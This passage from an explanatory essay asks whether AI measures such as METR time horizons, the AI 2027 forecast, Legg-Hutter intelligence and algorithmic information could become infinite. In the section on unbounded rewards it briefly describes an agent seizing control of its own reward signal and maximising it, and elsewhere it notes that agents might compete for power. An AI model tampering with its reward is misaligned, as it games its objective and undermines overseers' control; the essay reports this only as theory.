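If the failure rate falls by the same percentage every year, the horizon grows exponentially and never becomes infinite. If the failure rate instead starts at 1% and falls by 0.1 percentage points every year, the horizon is 693 hours after nine years and infinite after ten.

Ord's theorem on rounds of improvement does not rule this out, because it assumes each round adds a finite amount to the measure. A single new model that never failed would take the horizon from 693 hours to infinity in one step, without ever shorter rounds or any infinite resource.

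Real failures are less random than this model assumes. In METR's tests, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With a constant failure rate, it would have had mixed results on nearly all of them. Success therefore depends heavily on which skills a task requires, not just on its length.

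An infinite horizon also doesn't require perfect reliability. By METR's definition, a system has an infinite horizon if it succeeds more than half the time on tasks of every length. Ord treats an infinite horizon and perfect reliability as equivalent, which they are if the failure rate is constant. He adds that a system with an infinite horizon might still learn too slowly or lack creativity, and that other systems could solve harder problems with much less compute. He considers the time horizon a poor tool for detecting an intelligence explosion because it can become infinite while other measures of intelligence stay finite.

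### The AI 2027 forecast

The best-known forecast with an infinite time horizon comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. One of its supporting documents, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when AI companies will have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do all the coding of a leading company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply.

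One of the two methods Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic used extends METR's trend. They measure the length of task a model can complete with an 80% success rate, which was 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and assume that the next doubling takes 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that later doublings would take equally long, 45% that they would get shorter, and 10% that they would get longer. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%.

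If doublings get shorter, each one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all of them is

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling time, or in December 2028 if the first doubling starts in March 2025. This corresponds to p = 1.15 in the growth equation. The table compares the two curves without the model's other adjustments, such as AI systems speeding up research. A working year is 2,000 hours.

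| Months after March 2025 | Horizon if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Horizon if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 14 | 2.2 hours | 2.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 working years |
| 44 | 219 hours | 9 million working years |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

The horizon a superhuman coder needs matters less on the accelerating curve. Lifland's central estimate was ten working years on tasks like METR's, and Jurkovic's was a month and a half. With constant doubling times, the horizon reaches Lifland's level after 73 months and Jurkovic's after 45, a gap of 28 months. With shrinking doubling times, it reaches them after 37 and 29 months, a gap of only eight.

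### The dispute over the 10%

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) derives the equation for this curve, which the forecast had described only in words. The date of the infinity depends on the first doubling time and the 10% reduction, but not on the starting horizon or the horizon a superhuman coder needs. If the starting horizon were a nanosecond and the requirement were a trillion years, the curve would still reach it before the end of 2029.

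This test is somewhat unfair, because it keeps the first doubling time at 4.5 months while making the system far less capable. Lifland had already written, in a May 2025 update to the forecast, that anyone who greatly lowers the starting horizon should also lower the probability of acceleration. But the test does show how much the date of the infinity depends on the first doubling time and the percentage by which each later doubling time shrinks. If that reduction were 5% instead of 10%, the infinity would move from December 2028 to September 2032, and at 15% it would move to September 2027. The original model fixed the reduction at 10%, with no uncertainty.

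Lifland and Jurkovic had two main reasons for expecting acceleration. METR had found, from few data points, a doubling time of about 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, compared with seven months for 2019 to 2025 as a whole. They also thought that people find it easier to go from one-month to two-month tasks than from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal objects that a recent speed-up fits many curves and might be a one-off. An amateur may also be able to do a week-long job by following tutorials, while a year-long job takes experience, and AI systems have fewer examples of long projects to learn from.

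In a footnote, Lifland and Jurkovic questioned whether even an AI system far better than people would have an infinite horizon. METR grades AI systems on whether they succeed, not on whether they do better than people would. If success keeps getting rarer as tasks get longer, as it does for people, the success rate could eventually fall below any required level, and the horizon would be finite.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defends the infinite horizon by distinguishing two meanings of task length. If length means intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps, an infinite horizon sounds absurd, because some tasks will always be too hard. If it means the time taken by people who complete the task, an infinite horizon only requires the AI system to do everything people can do, reliably and efficiently enough. An infinite horizon is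 then possible, but the measure cannot distinguish between systems that have passed people at every length.

The paper also describes growth in terms of effective compute instead of calendar time. It argues that an AI system will surpass people at tasks of every length after some finite amount of effective compute, so the horizon must become infinite at that point. The paper does not expect the same of every measure. Its best guess is that the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by a constant amount each time effective compute is multiplied by a given factor, which would keep the index finite at any finite amount of effective compute.

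Lifland became more confident that doublings would get shorter, but less confident in the original calculation. In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview published in August, he gave shorter doublings a 90% probability but called the way he had chosen the 10% "more crude". He set the rate for the newer model mainly by estimating how hard various increases in the horizon would be. He reasons that a system able to do a hundred-year task already has nearly all the skills, such as planning and noticing its own mistakes, that it would need for a five-hundred-year one.

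The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the same data and put the infinity in 2045. Lifland answered that forecasts will have to depend on intuition until people agree on a trend to extrapolate. Filan also pointed out that METR bases its task lengths only on the people who succeed. If one person in 10,000 can do a task and needs an hour, it counts as a one-hour task. An AI system that succeeded at 30% of such tasks would have a 50% horizon of less than an hour on them, despite being far better at them than nearly everyone.

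### Revisions and the latest measurements

The AI Futures Project rejected most of titotal's criticisms but paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, for finding mistakes. Fixing one bug that titotal found moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months. With all the corrections, Lifland's median under the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

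AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced the forecast in December 2025 and moved the median date for full automation of coding roughly three to five years later, mainly because it better modelled how AI speeds up research. The original model had assumed that if AI systems make researchers twice as productive, progress is twice as fast, and had neglected that further improvements become harder to find. The date moved later even though AI Futures Project had grown more confident that the horizon will become infinite.

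Measurements have not yet settled which curve is right. METR found that an exponential fits the horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. Lifland suggests that if AI systems are approaching an infinite horizon, their success rate should begin to fall less steeply as tasks get longer. He said in the AXRP interview that this did not seem to be happening yet.

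The tests are running out of difficult tasks. METR (2026) introduced a larger set in January, but it still contained few tasks that were too hard for the newest models. In the AXRP interview, Filan, who worked at METR when it was recorded, gave the latest horizon as 14 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. At that point, 14 months after March 2025, the two curves in the forecast still differ by only about a third.

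If a model completed every task in the set, the data would put no upper limit on its time horizon. A calculated horizon could then be infinite just because METR had no harder tasks to give it.

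## Intelligence as expected reward, and reward per second

METR's tests can run out of hard tasks because people have to write the tasks. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes a measure of intelligence that covers every task a computer program can describe. This measure never runs out of harder tasks, but no agent can score more than 1. The score could become infinite only if the measure counted reward per second or if rewards had no upper limit.

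### Agents, environments and rewards

Legg and Hutter define intelligence informally as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent can be a program, an animal or a person, and the environment is whatever it interacts with. In each round the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that is higher when the agent is doing better. Rewards can set a goal for an agent that may not understand language, much as a trainer uses food to teach a dog a trick.

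One example is the Two Coins Game. A player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so the best strategy is always to guess one, which earns 50 cents a round on average. If each coin instead lands heads 90% of the time, guessing one earns an average of only 18 cents a round, while guessing two earns 81 cents. An intelligent agent would notice the bias and switch to guessing two. No agent can earn more than a dollar a round, however intelligent it is.

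To compare agents over many rounds, Legg and Hutter had to decide how much later rewards should count. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another earns 0.2 a round during 80 rounds of exploration and 1 a round after that. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the second leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. The usual solution is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but the choice of rate would affect which agents count as intelligent. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose rewards, added up over all rounds, never exceed 1. For example, an environment may give a reward of up to 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on.

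### The measure and its upper bound

An agent's score is a weighted sum over all environments that a program can simulate:

score = sum of 2^(−K) × V

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. This weighting follows Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. If an intelligence test includes the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected next number is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

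The score can't exceed 1, because V is never more than 1 and the weights add up to at most 1. If you write a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, the chance that the first K tosses spell out a particular K-bit program is 2^(−K). Legg and Hutter use a programming language in which no program is the beginning of another, so a series of tosses can start with at most one program, and the chances for all programs add up to at most 1. Each environment's weight is the chance of tossing its shortest program. Since each environment has a different shortest program, the weights also add up to at most 1.

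No agent scores exactly 0 or 1. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that some environments give no reward whatever the agent does, which keeps every score below 1, and others always give the maximum reward, which keeps every score above 0.

The following toy version has only three environments. The first rewards the agent for pressing the left button, the second rewards it whenever it changes its action, and the third is chess. The program lengths and rewards are invented, and real programs for these environments would be much longer.

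| Environment | Length, K | Weight | Random agent | Chess program | Simple learner | Learner with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left button | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Alternation | 4 bits | 0.0625 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 0.001 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | | 0.156 | 0.001 | 0.256 | 0.281 |

The simple learner tracks which button has given the best reward, and the learner with memory also considers its own last action. The chess program does nothing outside chess, so it comes last despite playing perfectly. Legg and Hutter likewise argue that the chess computer Deep Blue would score below a very basic learning program. An agent that collected the full reward in all three environments would score only 0.313, the sum of the three weights.

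### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. It starts with the same weights as the measure, and after each observation it gives more weight to the environments that made this observation likely. It then considers every plan, calculates each plan's weighted average reward across the environments, and takes the first step of the best one. It explores only when the information is likely to increase its later reward.

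AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment, as Genewein and colleagues note, but no agent does better on the weighted average. Legg and Hutter illustrate the difference with a game in which a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player wins the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. After twelve rounds an intelligent player will say yes again, but the stranger shoots anyone who says yes in round 13. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

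Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute the length of the shortest program for every environment. But ordinary programs can get as close to AIXI's score as anyone likes. Leike and Hutter prove this with a program that looks up AIXI's first k actions in a table and then acts arbitrarily. If each round counts half as much as the one before, the first 20 rounds account for all but a millionth of the possible reward. With ten possible observations per round, the table would need about 10^19 entries.

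A series of ever better machines could therefore keep approaching AIXI's score without reaching it. As with chess strength, a different scale could make the machines' scores grow without limit. But on the original scale the score has a finite upper limit, which Hutter says would, at face value, make an intelligence explosion impossible.

The limit comes from how Legg and Hutter defined the measure, so it doesn't show that minds are limited. They anticipated the objection that the universe's rewards need not stay below 1, and replied that a reward is an interpretation of what happens in the world, so whoever sets the goal can also set the limit.

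### Reward per step and reward per second

The Legg-Hutter score measures time in rounds rather than seconds. The environment waits for the agent's next action, so two agents that make the same choices get the same score even if one is a million times faster. A measure that takes speed into account could use expected reward per second. This would need a different limit on rewards, because if the total can never exceed 1, the average reward per second approaches zero over a very long time.

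Suppose instead that each step pays at most R and that the agent takes s steps a second. In T seconds it takes sT steps and earns at most sTR. Dividing by T gives

reward per second ≤ sR

Better decisions can raise the average reward per step to at most R, so the rate can become infinite only if s or R grows without limit. In the Two Coins Game with fair coins, an agent that always guesses one already plays optimally, so it can earn more only by playing faster or for higher stakes.

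How much a faster agent gains depends on how quickly the world responds. In the table, the agent plays either a simulated version of the game, which responds immediately, or one with real coins, which take two seconds to toss and settle.

| Guesses the agent can make per second | Reward per round | Reward per second, simulated coins | Reward per second, real coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.25 |
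| 10 | $0.50 | $5 | $0.25 |
| 1,000 | $0.50 | $500 | $0.25 |
| unlimited | $0.50 | infinite | $0.25 |

Simulated coins can be flipped as fast as the agent guesses. If the agent's speed became infinite at some date, its reward per second would become infinite too, even though it would still be making the same guess as on the first day. This infinity is just the infinity in computing speed, measured in dollars, and the same physical limits rule it out.

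An infinite reward rate can still produce a finite total. Suppose the agent's speed, relative to its starting speed, is 1/√(1 − t/10) after t years. Its reward per second becomes infinite after ten years, but by then the agent has collected only as much as it would have earned in 20 years at its starting speed. If its relative speed is 10/(10 − t) instead, both the rate and the total become infinite after ten years.

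With real coins, if the world offers w opportunities a second, the agent can earn at most wR per second. Faster thinking may help it choose better, but once it chooses as well as possible, more speed doesn't increase its reward per second. If waiting steps count, its reward per step falls towards zero as it speeds up. Genewein and colleagues list real time among the fundamental limits on superintelligence, because some processes, such as the weather, living organisms and economies, may be too complex to simulate precisely enough, so even a very fast agent would have to wait for them.

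The agent could toss coins at many tables at once. With n tables it could earn up to nwR per second. This rate becomes infinite only if the agent has infinitely many tables or can make each of them infinitely fast.

### Rewards without an upper limit

The remaining possibility is that R grows without limit. Suppose an agent presses a button once a second, and after t years a machine pays it 10/(10 − t) dollars per press. The agent's reward per second becomes infinite after ten years only because the payment increases, although the agent has not changed.

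An agent might also gain control of its own reward signal. Legg and Hutter note that a perfect agent with such control could give itself the maximum reward all the time, and compare this to taking drugs. If rewards had no maximum, the agent could write down larger and larger numbers, but they would stay finite as long as its memory was finite. A 64-bit counter, for example, can't go above about 18 billion billion.

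Unlimited rewards cause a deeper problem for any agent that has to compare plans, because a plan's expected reward can be infinite even if the actual reward is always finite. Suppose that an environment pays $2 with a probability of 1/2, $4 with a probability of 1/4, $8 with a probability of 1/8, and so on. Each of the infinitely many possibilities adds $1 to the expected reward, so the expected reward is infinite. But the chance of receiving more than $1,000 is only about 0.2%.

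Making large rewards less likely would fix this example, but not the general problem. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) considers an agent that, like AIXI, treats every computable environment as possible. The agent's utility function assigns a number, such as the total reward, to its entire sequence of observations. The paper proves that if this function is computable and has no upper limit, the expected utility of every plan is either infinite or undefined.

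The proof uses environments that ignore what the agent does and show it something of enormous utility. Such an environment needs only a short program that calculates a huge number and a standard routine that searches for observations with at least that much utility. As programs get longer, the largest number they can produce grows faster than any function that a program can calculate. De Blanc assumes that a program can calculate a lower limit for each environment's probability, so the probabilities can't shrink fast enough to compensate. Probability times utility is therefore at least 1 for infinitely many environments, and the sum can't be finite.

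This infinity does not indicate progress, because the environments in the proof give every agent the same reward. A plan to do nothing therefore has an infinite or undefined expected utility, just as a brilliant plan does. The agent also has this problem from its first step, before it has learned or improved anything. If two plans both have infinite expected utility, the agent has no basis for choosing the better one, even if one would earn a dollar more than the other in every possible environment.

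De Blanc suggests several ways to avoid this problem. The simplest is to bound the utility function. An earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), shows that if a program can calculate the utility function, expected utilities are finite only when the function is bounded. The agent could also rule out some computable environments, or use a utility function that no program can calculate. Legg and Hutter avoid the problem by capping total reward in their environments at 1.

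Even when utility is bounded, there may be no best plan. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces AIXI's rewards with more general utility functions and describes a case in which the agent should act eventually but would always do better to wait one more step. For example, an agent might receive 1 − 1/n if it first acts at step n, and nothing if it never acts. Waiting from step 10 to step 100 would raise its utility from 0.9 to 0.99, and waiting longer would always raise it further, but never to 1. The lack of a best plan is therefore not evidence that anything could become infinite.

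### Dependence on the reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer on which the programs run. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this, but note that changing the machine can't lengthen the shortest program by more than the length of a translator between the two machines. Even a 100-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, about 10^30.

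In the toy example, a machine with the rules of chess built in might need only 1 bit to describe chess, but 12 and 14 bits to describe the other two environments. The chess program would then score 0.5, and every other agent in the table would score almost nothing.

Leike and Hutter prove that this can happen to any ranking. For every agent that a computer can run, including one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost as high as possible. AIXI can do terribly if the test uses a different machine from the one that defines AIXI. Suppose an environment never gives any reward if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and always gives the maximum reward otherwise. On a machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with any other action scores at least 0.999.

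A bad machine can also ruin AIXI's behaviour by making it almost certain at the start that it will never receive another reward if it departs from some arbitrary rule. AIXI then follows the rule as long as doing so earns some reward, and never finds out that this belief is false. When its task is to predict a series of bits, it might get only a third of them right, fewer than by guessing at random.

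Legg and Hutter respond by choosing a simple reference machine. They expect the choice between simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents, and say that their ranking of very basic agents is not particularly sensitive to it. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to define which machines are natural. One could require a short translator to some standard machine, but that standard would still have to be chosen.

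Another response is to change the agent so that it explores more. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), extra exploration can reduce the damage from a bad starting point. Leike and Hutter warn that this exploration can sacrifice a great deal of reward or be dangerous. More exploration also would not make the score independent of the machine.

The objection is strong against using the measure to rank two particular agents, but it does not affect the upper bound, because the weights add up to at most 1 on every reference machine.

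### What the score leaves out

The measure does not account for the amount of computation used, although many definitions of intelligence include efficiency. Kurzweil, for example, defines intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time.

Legg and Hutter reply that people do not normally judge intelligence by the resources behind it. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. They agree that efficiency matters, but treat intelligence per unit of computation as a separate quantity. Like the efficiency of AI workers, this quantity could become infinite only if the agent needed no computation.

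Hutter is also concerned that even if all highly advanced agents score almost as high as AIXI, a tiny difference might decide which of them survives or gains power. He compares this to races won by a split second, but admits that the analogy is weak.

The weights in the formula make his concern more plausible. If the shortest program for an environment has 1,000 bits, an agent's entire performance there affects its score by at most 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301). Two agents could perform very differently in that environment while their scores agreed to 300 decimal places. An intelligence explosion could therefore raise the score only slightly. Hutter also doubts that people are already close to the top of the scale, but can't rule it out.

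In *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?* (2012), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel questions whether reward is the right concept. Maximising it might be a habit of early minds that live with material scarcity, and minds far beyond the human level might require concepts that people do not yet have. Goertzel quotes the computer scientist Matt Mahoney, who argues that evolution, humanity and the internet already exceed a human brain in knowledge and computing power, though none of them, except perhaps evolution, seems to work by maximising reward.

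Legg and Hutter's framework has a partial answer. A tester can use reward to grade performance on a task, even if the mind being tested doesn't care about the reward. Legg and Hutter also argue that an agent without any goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but that nobody could observe its intelligence. This answer works for minds that would cooperate with a test, but a mind that ignored every reward would get a low and uninformative score. Goertzel calls these thoughts speculative, and they give a reason to doubt that this measure would show what had happened, but no reason to expect an infinity.

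### Measures without a top score

In the toy example, perfect chess adds only 0.001 to an agent's score because the Legg-Hutter measure gives easy environments more weight than difficult ones. Hibbard objects to this weighting in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* and proposes arranging environments in a series of increasingly difficult sets. An agent's intelligence is then the position of the most difficult set it can pass, so failures to collect small rewards elsewhere can't outweigh a success at level 50.

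The environments in this measure are evaders, opponents that try to keep a predictor from guessing their next move. With enough computing time, an evader can work out what a given predictor will guess and do the opposite. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (Alexander and Hibbard, 2021) separates two ideas in the proposal. The first is to judge a predictor by the evaders it can beat, based on how fast their running times grow as the game goes on. The second is Hibbard's method of ordering growth rates, which other methods could replace.

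Such a scale has no highest finite level, and an agent can be above all the finite levels. In Alexander and Hibbard's terms, an agent has "finite intelligence" if it fails against some evader in the series. An agent that learned to predict every evader would count as infinitely intelligent.

That infinity depends on which evaders are in the series. Suppose the evaders' running times grow in proportion to n at level 1, n² at level 2, n³ at level 3, and so on, where n is the number of rounds played. A predictor that beats every evader whose running time grows as 2^n also beats those at every numbered level, because 2^n eventually outgrows every fixed power of n, so its intelligence on this scale is infinite. Yet it may lose to an evader whose running time grows as 2^(2^n), and a predictor that beats this evader too would rank higher. Number systems with many different infinite numbers, such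 as the hyperreals, can express the difference.

Infinite intelligence in this sense doesn't require infinite speed or improvements that come faster and faster. Programmers could in principle replace a predictor of finite intelligence with one of infinite intelligence in a single step, just as one new model could make METR's time horizon infinite.

Samuel Alexander has also proposed comparing agents without scoring them. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) treats each environment as a voter in an election between two agents, with its vote going to the agent that earns more reward there. Simple majority voting can produce a cycle. If three environments rank agents A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

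An ultrafilter avoids this by fixing in advance which groups of environments can decide a vote. The overlap of any two deciding groups must also be a deciding group. If A beats B throughout one deciding group and B beats C throughout another, A beats C throughout their overlap, so A wins that vote too. Mathematicians can prove that suitable rules exist for infinitely many environments, but the only ones they can write out let a single environment decide everything.

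This method produces only a ranking, so the question of whether intelligence had become infinite would have no meaning.

### The endpoint in *From AGI to ASI*

*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues including Legg and Hutter, uses Legg and Hutter's measure to describe a continuum of intelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly at the level of a median human, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) is well above it. The paper illustrates ASI with a system that outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. AIXI is at the far end of the continuum, and ever more powerful ASI systems could approach it but never equal it.

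Genewein and colleagues give no scores for AGI or ASI and describe their use of the measure as "not literal". They use the continuum to make sense of the idea that a system can be more intelligent across an increasingly wide range of tasks. They also accept that the average over all computable worlds may not be the right guide to building systems that are useful in this one, and that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice.

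Hutter had earlier suggested that, if AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible, competition in a society of software minds with ever more computing power might push each of them towards AIXI. He proposed identifying the intelligence singularity with a society of such agents, whose behaviour mathematicians could study in advance. In this singularity, intelligence on the Legg-Hutter scale would approach a maximum below 1.

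Progress toward AIXI could be slow even if computing power grew quickly. Genewein and colleagues say that some algorithms approximate AIXI and are guaranteed to improve with more computing power, but that brute-force versions would need very rapidly growing amounts of it for linear gains in intelligence. More sophisticated versions exist, but none is practical at scale yet.

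## Knowledge as information

Knowledge is the last of the quantities that might become infinite. The stock of ideas in economics is an index of productivity, not a measure of what anyone knows. Information theorists measure knowledge in bits, but they can use bits to count at least three different things.

Suppose an AI system photographs Jupiter's moons every night for ten years.

- **Received information** is what arrives through the telescope, perhaps many terabytes.
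- **Algorithmic information** is the length of the shortest program that reproduces what the system has stored. A table of the moons' positions may need only the law of gravity, some starting values and a list of small measurement errors.
- **Worked-out conclusions** are facts that already follow from what the system has stored, such as the date of an eclipse in the next century, but that take calculation to find.

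### Information received from the world

A system that receives B bits a second for T seconds receives BT bits, or about 3 × 10^16 bits a year at a billion bits a second. The system may learn much less than that, since a camera pointed at a blank wall can send as many bits as one pointed at the sky.

Thinking can't replace a missing observation. If someone tosses a coin behind a screen, an AI system can't work out how it landed, and neither can any successor it builds. By the data-processing inequality, no calculation can extract more information about the outside world than the observations and background knowledge already contain.

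Memory is also limited. In 1981, the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived an upper bound on the information that fits inside a sphere of radius R containing energy E:

bits ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

Here c is the speed of light and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For one kilogram of matter in a sphere with a radius of ten centimetres, the Bekenstein bound is about 2.6 × 10^42 bits. The capacity of a one-kilogram drive that holds 12.5 terabytes, or 10^14 bits, could double 94 times before reaching that bound. A larger store could hold more, but its size and energy, and therefore its capacity, would still be finite on any date.

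The information a system has received can become infinite by some date only if its bandwidth grows without limit before then. To keep all of that information, the system would also need infinite energy or infinite size. If it erased old data to make room, the total it had received could become infinite while its knowledge stayed finite.

### How much there is to learn about a world's laws

New observations can continue forever even after there are no new laws left to discover. Solomonoff proved a precise version of this claim for an ideal predictor he had introduced in the 1960s.

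The predictor receives a sequence one bit at a time and gives a probability for the next bit. It starts with every possible program and gives a program of length L the weight 2^(−L), much as the Legg-Hutter measure weights environments. After each bit, it discards the programs that did not print that bit. The probability it gives to 1 as the next bit is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that print 1 next.

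Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence. The weights add up to at most 1 at the start, and the correct program's weight of 2^(−1000) always remains. Whenever the predictor gives the actual next bit a probability of one half or less, it discards at least half of the remaining weight. This can happen at most 1,000 times, even if the sequence never ends, because one more halving would leave less than the correct program's weight.

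The usual statement adds up all the errors, including small ones. If the predictor gives the actual next bit a probability of 0.9, its error is 0.1. For a sequence whose shortest program has K bits, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), by Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter, gives the bound

total error ≤ K ln 2

With K = 1,000, the errors add up to at most 693. The sequence can look very irregular. One of Rathmanner and Hutter's examples is every 74th digit of π, which people would find hard to recognise but a short program can print.

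Solomonoff's theorem also covers worlds that involve chance. The error is then the squared difference between the predictor's probability and the true one. Its expected total is less than K ln 2 plus a constant, where K is now the length of the shortest program that calculates the true probabilities. In *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Hutter describes this as the key result justifying the predictor's use for long sequences of low complexity.

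An observer can therefore learn only a finite amount about the laws of a computable world. For a fair coin, the predictor soon assigns heads a probability close to one half. Each later toss still provides an unpredictable bit but reveals almost nothing more about the coin. To keep learning about laws without limit, an observer would need a world whose laws no finite program can describe. Even then, it could learn only a finite amount by any given date, unless it had received infinitely many bits by then.

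No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor exactly, and approximations can do far worse. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that an approximation can be extremely close to the ideal predictor on average and still have a total error that grows in proportion to 2^K in some worlds. In the proof, the approximation differs from the ideal predictor only after histories to which the ideal predictor assigns very low probability, but those histories are certain to occur in the chosen world. If K is 100 and the average gap between the two predictors is a billionth, the total error can be around 10^21, up to a constant factor. This error is finite, but a real learner might need an impractical amount of data to find all the laws.

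### Algorithmic information in a closed system

The algorithmic information in an object is the length of its shortest description, however much space the object itself takes up. A file of a million zeros has very little, because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has about a million bits, because it has no pattern for a program to use. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, point out that random objects score highest on this measure although they contain no interesting structure.

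A closed program, which receives no input and uses no true randomness, can add hardly any algorithmic information to what it started with. To describe its complete state after n steps, it is enough to give the original program, the number n, and a short instruction to run the program for n steps and then stop. Writing n in binary takes about log₂ n bits, so

information after n steps ≤ information at the start + log₂ n + a small extra

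The extra bits cover the instruction and mark where the number n ends. For 2^100 steps, n adds roughly 100 bits at most, though a computer that performs 10^18 steps a second would need about 40,000 years to run them. If the program stops by itself, describing its final output does not require n, because there is no need to specify when to read the output.

Even if computing speed became infinite in finite time, this bound would barely change until the last moment. Suppose the same computer speeds up in proportion to 10/(10 − t), where t is in years, so that its speed becomes infinite after ten years. The log₂ n term is 85 bits after one year and 92 bits with one second left. The bound would become infinite only if the program completed infinitely many steps, which physics appears to rule out.

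An open system can gain algorithmic information much faster than a closed one, but the information may not be useful. For example, a computer that stores the output of a physical random-number generator producing a billion bits a second gains up to a billion bits of algorithmic information a second. Its algorithmic information could become infinite by some date only if it had received and stored infinitely many bits by then, and even those bits might contain no useful knowledge.

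### Mahoney's argument against self-improvement

The computer scientist Matt Mahoney used the limit on closed programs to question whether AI systems could improve themselves. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, a message to a mailing list about the singularity, Mahoney (2008) asked whether anyone had a working model of recursive self-improvement (RSI). One of his reasons for doubt was that a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, "cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity".

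Three months later, Mahoney announced a draft paper with a formal definition and what he called a rather trivial self-improving program. Yampolskiy summarises the definition in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*. A goal is a rule that scores each output, and a program has that goal if its score rises without limit as it gets more time. A self-improving program writes a successor that does better on the same goal, the successor writes another, and so on for ever.

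Mahoney proved that the nth program in such a series has at most on the order of log n bits of algorithmic information, where n now counts generations. Anyone who has the first program and n can recreate the nth program by running the first, then its successor, and so on. A million generations add only about 20 bits. Yampolskiy concludes that the programs could gain very little knowledge in practice.

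But a score can rise enormously while the algorithmic information hardly changes. Suppose the goal is to print a large number. The first program prints the number of seconds it has been given, the second prints twice that number, and so on, with each program writing the next by adding 1 to its multiplier. The millionth program scores a million times as much as the first in the same time, but contains only about 20 more bits of algorithmic information. Mahoney's theorem therefore doesn't limit how much better a program can become, because it only limits how much longer the program's shortest description can get.

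The theorem also applies only to systems that learn nothing from outside. In a message quoted in *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008), Mahoney wrote that recursive self-improvement should not use "external information not available at the start". He therefore excluded machine learning, human education, evolution and economic development. The theorem doesn't cover AI developers who collect data and run experiments in the world. It doesn't cover people either, since Mahoney estimated that a genome of only 10^7 bits produces a brain that can learn 10^9 bits of knowledge.

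A Twitter user revived the argument in 2023, this time from the premise that a program that predicts the world better must have more algorithmic information. Since no program can output another with more algorithmic information than it has itself, a program would then be unable to build a better successor.

The second step is correct for closed programs, apart from a small constant, but the premise is false. A multiplication program that gives a thousand randomly chosen wrong answers has more algorithmic information than a correct program, because a full description has to specify the mistakes. If the faulty program found and removed them, it would become both better and simpler.

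The premise would be true if the first program were the shortest possible at its level of ability. Any better program would then need at least as many bits, and usually more. But nobody has reason to expect the first AI system people write to be that short. The shortest program might also be far too slow to use.

### AlphaZero before and after training

The most important thing missing from algorithmic information is running time. AlphaZero, a 2017 DeepMind program, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It started with the rules and a learning algorithm, and used no human games.

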